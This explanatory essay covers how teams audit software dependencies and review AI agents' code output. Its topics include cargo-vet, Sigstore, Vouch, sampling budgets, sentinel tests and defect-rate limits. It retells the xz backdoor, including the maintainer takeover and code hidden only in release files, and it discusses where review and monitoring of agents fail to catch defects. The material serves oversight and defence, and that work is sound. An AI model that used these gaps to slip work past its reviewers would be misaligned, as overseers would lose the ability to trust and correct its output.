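Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* compares the packages that three large projects use. Firefox had 406, the Rust compiler 357 and Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, 310. Each project shared about half of its packages with at least one of the others, and 107 were common to all three. The projects would need 1,073 audits if they worked separately but about 750 if they shared audits, ignoring differences between versions.

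A project imports another's audits by adding the audit file's web address to its settings. Mozilla's *Importing Audits* explains that imports are not transitive, so if project A imports B's audits and B imports C's, A does not automatically get C's. This keeps A from relying on reviewers it has never assessed.

The importing project also has to understand the criteria. Under Mozilla's "safe-to-deploy" standard, a package should not introduce a serious security flaw, but auditors don't have to check all of its logic, so a package that calculates sales tax incorrectly could pass. Other projects add their own requirements. In an example from Chromium, a package has to meet a standard for safe cryptography as well as Mozilla's basic standard for running code.

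Cargo-vet entries record the version, the criteria and, optionally, the reviewer's name and notes, but they have no signature field. Their security depends on who can edit the audit file. Mozilla warns that when someone submits an audit, "there is no real way to check their work". It advises projects to accept audits only from people they would trust to approve a stranger's code on their own.

### Reviewing only what changed

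When a package changes, a reviewer can start from an earlier audit. In one of Mozilla's examples, a project needs a package with 2,033 lines, and Mozilla has already audited a version that differs by only 17. At 200 lines an hour, a full audit would take about ten hours, while auditing the difference would take about five minutes. The old audit and the new one together cover the version the project needs.

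Reviewing only the changed lines is not always enough. Suppose a program accepts names of up to 100 characters and stores them in a space that holds 100. A new version raises the limit to 200. This one-line change looks harmless, but the storage space is defined in another file and still holds only 100. Mozilla therefore requires auditors to read enough of the old code to be sure that the new version still meets the criteria.

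Small changes also accumulate. After 50 updates of 17 lines each, people may have replaced 850 of the 2,033 lines without anyone reading the package as a whole. A team should schedule a full review after a certain number of changes.

### What in-toto and Sigstore prove

*in-toto* is a framework for recording how people and machines produced a piece of software. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the hashes of the files they received and produced. Anyone who checks the records can confirm that the authorised parties carried out the steps and that no file changed between steps.

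*Sigstore* makes signing easier. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as email, and receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes. Sigstore then adds the signature to a public log, so signers don't have to protect a permanent key.

A valid signature shows that a particular key or account signed a particular file. It doesn't show how carefully the signer read the file, if at all, or whether the file is correct.

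### Vouching for producers

In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system that lets open-source projects decide who may contribute. Willison's *Vouch* (2026) describes it as a way to deal with the flood of worthless AI-generated contributions. Hashimoto argues in mitchellh's *Vouch* (2026) that writing a plausible change used to take enough effort to keep out many unqualified people, and that AI has removed that barrier.

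A trusted member of a project can vouch for a newcomer with a short comment, or *denounce* someone to block them. The project can automatically close contributions from people nobody has vouched for. It can also read other projects' lists, so a person trusted by one project can contribute to several. Hashimoto calls the system experimental and uses it for Ghostty, his terminal program.

Vouch lists cover people. Recognised bots pass without a vouch, and an AI agent working through a person's account benefits from that person's standing. The list has no separate fields for an expiry date or a type of task. Unless the project adds its own rules, someone who once corrected spelling in the manual could have the same status as an expert in the project's security code.

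A team can also give lighter review to an AI agent with a good record. To justify this, it needs:

- a record for one model version and one type of task;
- random checks of that agent's work, including outputs nobody complained about;
- the number of checks and defects, and the reviewers' detection rate;
- further random checks after the lighter review begins.

Suppose an agent makes 100 routine updates a week, and reviewers catch 80% of the defects in the updates they check. After 375 clean checks, which support a defect rate below 1%, the team reduces its reviews to 10 random updates a week. If the defect rate then rises to 5%, reviewers will find 0.4 defects a week on average. They will need about two and a half weeks to find the first, and by then the agent will have produced about 12 defects.

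Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends giving agents more authority one type of action at a time, based only on evidence about that type. An agent that updates packages well has not shown that it can safely change a database. Some actions should always require approval.

A new model version is a different system, so its count of clean checks should restart at zero. A team that wants to give the new version some credit for the old checks could count each one as a tenth of a new check. Then 375 old checks would replace about 37 of the next 375. But the fraction is a guess, and the resulting bound on the defect rate no longer has a statistical guarantee.

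### How trust weakens along a chain

Suppose a company trusts a consultant, who recommends a vendor, who vouches for a subcontractor, who vouches for an AI agent. If each of these four judgements is right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, all four are right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With ten judgements, the figure falls to about 60%.

If everyone in the chain relied on the same misleading test results, their judgements would not be independent, and they would tend to be wrong together. This doesn't necessarily make the chain less reliable. All four judgements would be right 95% of the time if their mistakes always coincided, and at least 80% of the time however their mistakes were related.

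Shared mistakes do more damage when people count endorsements. A second endorsement adds nothing if the second person copied the first, just as a second AI checker adds nothing if it misses the same defects as the first.

This is a problem for the website in rosslazer's forum post *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*. The site collects Vouch lists from across GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. Its creator plans to let projects use the data to approve contributors automatically. If ten projects copied a name from the same list, the score could count one decision ten times. Anyone building an index like this should first find out which vouches came from someone's own experience.

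### Showing reviewers what to check

A reviewer whose approval will cover many outputs needs to see the important information first. For a revised sales report, the screen could show, in this order:

1. The claim to approve, such as "All third-quarter figures match the ledger".
2. Any checks that failed or did not run.
3. The parts that changed since the last approved version.
4. The evidence for each changed figure, next to that figure.

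The AI's explanation should come later, because explanations can raise reviewers' confidence without helping them detect errors. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could reduce overreliance on AI in difficult maze tasks when they made its mistakes easier to spot. Similarly, a review by Fok and Weld, cited by Jarmak, found that explanations rarely helped a person and an AI do better together than either did alone, unless they helped the person verify the answer. A link from each figure to its ledger entry is therefore more useful than a long account of how the AI wrote the report.

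Interrupting the reviewer can also help. Jarmak describes an experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested *cognitive forcing functions* on 199 participants. These make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Unlike explanations, they reduced overreliance, though they did not eliminate it. Participants rated the most effective versions worst, so a team that chooses its review screen by a satisfaction survey may pick one with which reviewers catch fewer errors.

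These experiments did not test the screen described above, and people reviewing code or reports may behave differently. A team can test the screen by randomly assigning each sentinel task to the old or new version and asking reviewers how confident they are. To reliably notice a rise in the detection rate from 80% to 90%, the team needs about 200 sentinels on each screen, which takes 16 weeks at 25 a week across both. If only confidence rises, the new screen may be worse, because reviewers will be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

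### When a shared approval is wrong

Suppose approvers wrongly accept 1% of rules and each rule covers 2,000 outputs. That makes 20 defective outputs per rule on average, the same as if reviewers checked outputs one at a time and wrongly accepted 1% of them. But with rules, all the defects come from one rule in 100, which produces 2,000 of them at once.

A second reviewer is therefore much more valuable for checking a rule than for checking a single output. The table is based on the assumptions that the second reviewer catches 80% of the first reviewer's mistakes, each defect costs the firm $2,000, and review costs $100 an hour.

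| Approval | Average harm prevented | Cost of second review |
|---|---|---|
| One output | $16 | $50 |
| Rule covering 2,000 outputs | $32,000 | $800 |

The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's conclusions. The team can also limit the damage by releasing 20 outputs, then 200, then the rest, with enough time between stages for problems to appear. Google's Arm migration used a similar gradual release.

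Trusted people can also be hostile. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan became a maintainer too. Two releases in early 2024 contained a *backdoor* that could have let the attacker run commands on other people's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March while investigating why remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then, the releases had reached some test versions of Linux but few stable ones.

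Jia Tan had a record of more than two years and signed the xz releases with a legitimate key, so checking the signatures would not have revealed a problem. An attacker can build a good record on purpose, and an expiry date would have made little difference because the record would have looked good at each renewal. Part of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the public repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed that part. Mozilla warns that Rust packages can also differ from their repositories, so cargo-vet shows auditors the exact version that users download. A second person who compared the xz release with the repository would have had a better chance of noticing the difference.

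An attacker who steals a key doesn't need years of patience. Sigstore reduces this risk because its certificates expire within minutes and its public log lets people look for signatures they did not make. It offers less protection if the thief controls the signer's email account. When the team learns of a theft, it has to *revoke* the key by telling everyone to stop accepting it. Reliable timestamps show which signatures were made before the theft and may still be valid.

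Approvals given by honest mistake can also be revoked. In cargo-vet, an auditor can record that a version violates the criteria, and the tool will then reject it even if a project had made an exception for it. For AI outputs, a team needs a list of everything that relied on each approval, so that when it withdraws one, it knows which reports or code changes to recall.

Expiry dates are most useful when people's roles and abilities change. Mozilla lets an organisation approve all future releases of a package from one account, but for at most a year at a time. A 2024 copy of Firefox's audit records includes an approval by Paul Adenot that covers every release he published of an audio package between May 2019 and April 2024. He notes that he wrote most of the package and that Mozilla developers wrote or reviewed the rest. A single command can renew all the approvals that are about to expire,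 so an expiry date leads to a new review only if someone takes the time to do one.

Reviewers can also sign without reading. Cargo-vet requires auditors to type "yes" to certify that they have done the audit, which is just as easy for someone who hasn't. Jarmak suggests asking a question about the evidence instead. For a change to access permissions, the reviewer might have to name the rule that changed and point to a test in which the system correctly refused access.

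## A review plan worked through with numbers

Suppose the 10,000 weekly outputs in the running example are code changes, 200 of them defective, and the team can still do 500 reviews a week. The team must first decide how many defects it can tolerate, because that determines how it should allocate the reviews.

### Limits for each class of harm

The team sorts its changes by how much harm a defect could do and sets a maximum residual error rate for each class. It should do this before it has any results, so that nobody is tempted to choose limits the results already meet.

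| Harm | Examples | Changes per week | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Payments, access permissions, deletion of customer data | 40 | 0.5% |
| Medium | Features that customers use | 2,800 | 1% |
| Low | Internal tools, tests, documentation | 7,160 | 2% |

A person reviews every high-harm change, whatever its risk score. Meta has a similar rule. Adams et al. report that Meta's automated system excludes human-written changes to open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law, and code that already needs additional reviews. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

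If 2% of the 40 high-harm changes each week are defective and reviewers catch 80% of the defects, one defective change gets through about every six weeks. That is 0.4% of high-harm changes, just within the limit. A second, independent reviewer would reduce this to one every seven months but would add 40 reviews a week. The team should also release these changes gradually and be able to undo them quickly.

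### Automatic checks and entry requirements

Next, the team runs its builds, tests and fixed rules on every change and returns any that fail to the agents that wrote them. The 200 defects are those that remain after this step. An AI reviewer also reads every change, but its verdict only contributes to the risk score, because using it to block releases would hold back more changes than people could review.

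The team can also refuse to review a change that is too large, doesn't explain its purpose, or has no person responsible for it. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents' willingness to review a change depended on a limited scope, a clear reason for the change, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code. They did not reject changes simply because AI had written them.

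Developers also seem to like the idea of moving work back to authors. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. From a list of 14 changes to organisation and workflow, respondents most often chose self-review before submission as one of the two most helpful. The survey collected opinions and did not measure whether self-review reduced defects.

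### Splitting the 500 reviews

The team gives 400 reviews to the ranked queue and 100 to a random sample of the changes outside it. The queue contains the 40 high-harm changes and the 360 others with the highest review value, which is the harm a review is expected to prevent relative to its cost.

Suppose these 400 changes contain 55% of the defects, or 110. Reviewers remove 88 and miss 22. The other 90 defects are among the 9,600 changes outside the queue, a rate of 0.94%. If the team used all 500 reviews for the ranked queue, it would remove 96 defects a week, about 8 more than it does with the random sample.

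The 55% is optimistic, since the best model that Abreu and colleagues tested at Meta caught only about 26% of incident-causing changes when it flagged 5% of all changes. *DRS-OSS* (2025), which describes an open-source risk-scoring tool, reports that the 30% of test changes the tool scored as riskiest contained 86.4% of the risky ones. At that cut-off, the team would need to do 3,000 reviews a week.

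Sentinels, the test changes with known defects, also take up reviews. If the team uses 25 a week and takes them from the bottom of the ranked queue, its budget is:

| Use | Reviews per week |
|---|---|
| High-harm changes | 40 |
| Other changes with high review value | 335 |
| Random sample | 100 |
| Sentinels | 25 |
| **Total** | **500** |

At worst, this means about 82 real defects are removed instead of 88. The calculations below ignore this loss for simplicity.

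### Measuring what remains

A random sample of 100 changes contains 0.94 defective ones on average, and reviewers notice 0.75. They will find none in nearly half of all weeks. If the defect rate doubled, they would still find none in more than one week out of five, so a single week's result is weak evidence about the defect rate.

Over 13 weeks, the team checks 1,300 random changes and finds about ten defects. After correcting for missed defects, it estimates a defect rate of 0.96%, with a 95% upper bound of 1.6%. By then, it has released about 129,000 changes containing roughly 1,450 defects.

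The evidence is thinner for each class. Suppose three of the ten defects were in medium-harm changes and seven in low-harm ones.

| Harm | Random checks | Defects found | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 352 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Low | 948 | 7 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2% |

The low-harm changes outside the queue are within their limit. For medium-harm changes, the estimated rate is slightly above the limit, but three defects are too few to tell whether the true rate is above it too.

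The team decides every week what to release, so it needs faster information. It has several ways to get it:

- **Take more random samples.** With 200 a week, the team would find ten defects in about six and a half weeks. It would have only 300 reviews left for the ranked queue and could remove up to 22 fewer defects a week.
- **Sample medium-harm changes more often.** This gives an earlier answer for the class in doubt, provided the team weights the results when it calculates the overall rate.
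- **Watch the ranked queue and the sentinels.** Reviewers normally find 88 defects in the queue and catch 20 of the 25 sentinels each week, so a large fall in either number is visible within a week. Neither number measures the defects in unread changes, but both can show that something is wrong.

### When a limit is exceeded

The team should decide in advance how it will respond to stronger or weaker evidence. If the estimate for a class is above its limit, as it is for medium-harm changes, the team moves some ranked and random reviews to that class. If it had found seven defects in the 352 medium-harm checks instead of three, it would have had strong evidence that the true rate was above 1% and should have stopped releasing some of those changes unread.

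The team can't review all 2,600 medium-harm changes outside the queue, so it has to look for a narrower cause. If most of the defects came from one agent that makes 300 changes a week, the team can hold that agent's changes, review a sample, and return the rest to be redone. Meta can similarly pause automatic approval for one source after an incident, and it permanently blocks some sets of agent instructions that have caused incidents. It also caps how many changes each set of instructions can release per day without human review, which limits the damage a faulty agent can do before anyone notices. The highest cap, for sets with good safety records, is 2,000.

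### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table below changes one assumption in the plan. The table leaves out the one or two defects that the random reviews remove each week.

| Assumption | Defects removed per week | Defects outside the queue | Total defects released per week | Found in 13 weeks of random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 88 | 90 (0.94%) | 112 | 10 |
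| Detection rate of 50% | 55 | 90 (0.94%) | 145 | 6 |
| Queue contains 25% of defects | 40 | 150 (1.6%) | 160 | 16 |
| Risk score fails on a new model | 6 | 192 (2.0%) | 194 | 21 |
| Twice the output | 88 | 290 (1.5%) | 312 | 15 |

With a detection rate of 50%, the team releases more defects but finds fewer in its random sample. If it still assumed 80%, it would estimate a defect rate of 0.6% and conclude that the code had improved. Sentinels would expose this mistake quickly. If the team investigated whenever reviewers caught 15 or fewer of the 25 sentinels, it would investigate in under 2% of weeks at a detection rate of 80%, but in 89% of weeks at 50%.

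The third row is close to what Meta's trained model achieved and is a more cautious basis for planning than 55%.

If the risk score fails completely, the ranked queue is no better than a random selection, and the number of defects found there falls from 88 to 6. A manager might take this drop to mean that the new model writes better code. The sentinels can rule out careless reviewers as the cause, but only the random sample can show whether the defects have disappeared or moved outside the queue. To find out sooner, the team could use 300 of its 500 weekly reviews for random checks during a new model's first two weeks. If the score has failed, those checks will find about ten defects in that time, compared with three under the usual split. If the score still works, the team will remove up to 44 fewer defects in each of those weeks. The team can limit both risks by giving the new model only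 a small share of the work at first.

Doubling the output nearly triples the number of defects released, because there are 200 more defects and the team does no more reviews. The figure of 312 is probably an overestimate, since the riskiest 400 of 20,000 changes are likely to contain more defects than the riskiest 400 of 10,000. The team would need 800 ranked reviews to keep the defect rate outside the queue at 0.94%, but the random sample could stay at 100.

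### Where a bounty or deposit would help

A bounty would be most useful for features customers see, where their reports may reveal kinds of defects the risk score misses. It would add little for internal tools, or for payments and deleted data, where a report would come after the harm. It also can't replace the random sample, because the team wouldn't know which features customers had checked.

A deposit makes sense if an outside contractor supplies the changes, but not if the team runs the agents itself. The 100 random reviews can double as audits, but each change outside the queue has only about a 1% chance of being selected. The penalty would therefore have to exceed $2,400 to deter a contractor who could save $20 by leaving a defect.

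### How this compares with current practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents in use at companies between April and November 2025, drawing on interviews with 20 teams and survey responses about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 respondents answered the question about how they checked results. Of these, 23 (74%) relied on people and 16 (52%) used a language model as a judge. The 74% includes checks during development and doesn't show what share of the finished work people read.

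Some of the interviewed teams split their reviews much as this plan does. A language model rates its confidence in each answer, experts check the low-confidence answers, and people also check a random sample of the rest. One of these teams uses agents to help clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. Random checks are particularly valuable there because the team may otherwise learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money. The interviews show that companies can run this kind of process, but not how many errors it catches.

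Only 36% of the developers that Newman and colleagues surveyed in mid-2026 said they assessed a change's risk to decide how much attention to give it, and 13% of those asked about AI review used AI to decide which changes to review first. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

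### A similar plan for science

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes three levels of review for research done by AI agents:

1. Automated checks for consistency, correct formats and basic statistics.
2. Human review of random samples and of anything the checks flag.
3. Full human review of claims where a mistake would matter most.

These closely match the steps above, but Mo also wants people to review work before it is finished. An agent would have to stop for review when it moves from exploring ideas to testing a hypothesis, when its confidence falls below a set level, when it has used a set amount of computing time, or when its results look unusual. This suits research better than a review at the end, because an early mistake can waste weeks of experiments. Agents with a good record in one field would get lighter review there.

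One example in Mo's paper shows why error limits and sample sizes matter, though the paper gives neither. An AI system suggests 10,000 variants of a chemical compound, and 1% of them exploit a quirk in the data instead of a real biological effect. If experts check a random 100, they should find about one. They might dismiss it as an isolated mistake unless they calculate that one in 100 implies about 100 in the full set.

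Mo acknowledges that detailed records take up storage and can expose private data, that small research groups may not be able to afford the proposed system, and that required reviews can become a bottleneck. A laboratory could reduce these problems by letting agents explore freely and reserving human review for results it plans to publish or build on.

### Warning signs

**Reviewers approve everything.** In the original plan, 22% of changes in the ranked queue should fail review. A careful reviewer who reads 40 changes from that queue should reject about nine and would almost never approve all 40. Ten approvals in a row are normal in the random sample.

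The team should also check that a person did the review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes they studied on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code have declined in open-source AI research projects. Among accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, the share of changes with a human review fell below 30%. A drop in comments is a good reason to look at the sentinel results, though it does not prove that reviewers are careless.

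If reviewers catch 15 or fewer of the 25 sentinels in a week, the team should first check whether that week's sentinels were unusually hard. If they weren't, the team should reduce each person's workload or change how people review, and use the lower detection rate in its estimates until the rate recovers.

**Users find defects in changes with low risk scores.** Some such reports are normal. If the lower-scored half of changes contains 15% of all defects, as in Meta's simple model, it accounts for 30 of the 112 defects the team releases each week, or 27%. If half of users' reports concern these changes, the risk score may be failing. Users may also notice some kinds of defect more often, so the team should compare their reports with the random sample before retraining the score.

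**The queue keeps growing.** If the plan sends reviewers 550 changes a week and they can check 500, the backlog reaches a full week's work after ten weeks. Reviewers will feel pressure to hurry, and their detection rate may fall. The team should limit how many changes its agents submit, or raise the threshold for the ranked queue and openly accept a higher residual error rate. It shouldn't cut reviews from the random sample, because it would then lose its only direct measurement of defects in the changes that nobody reads.
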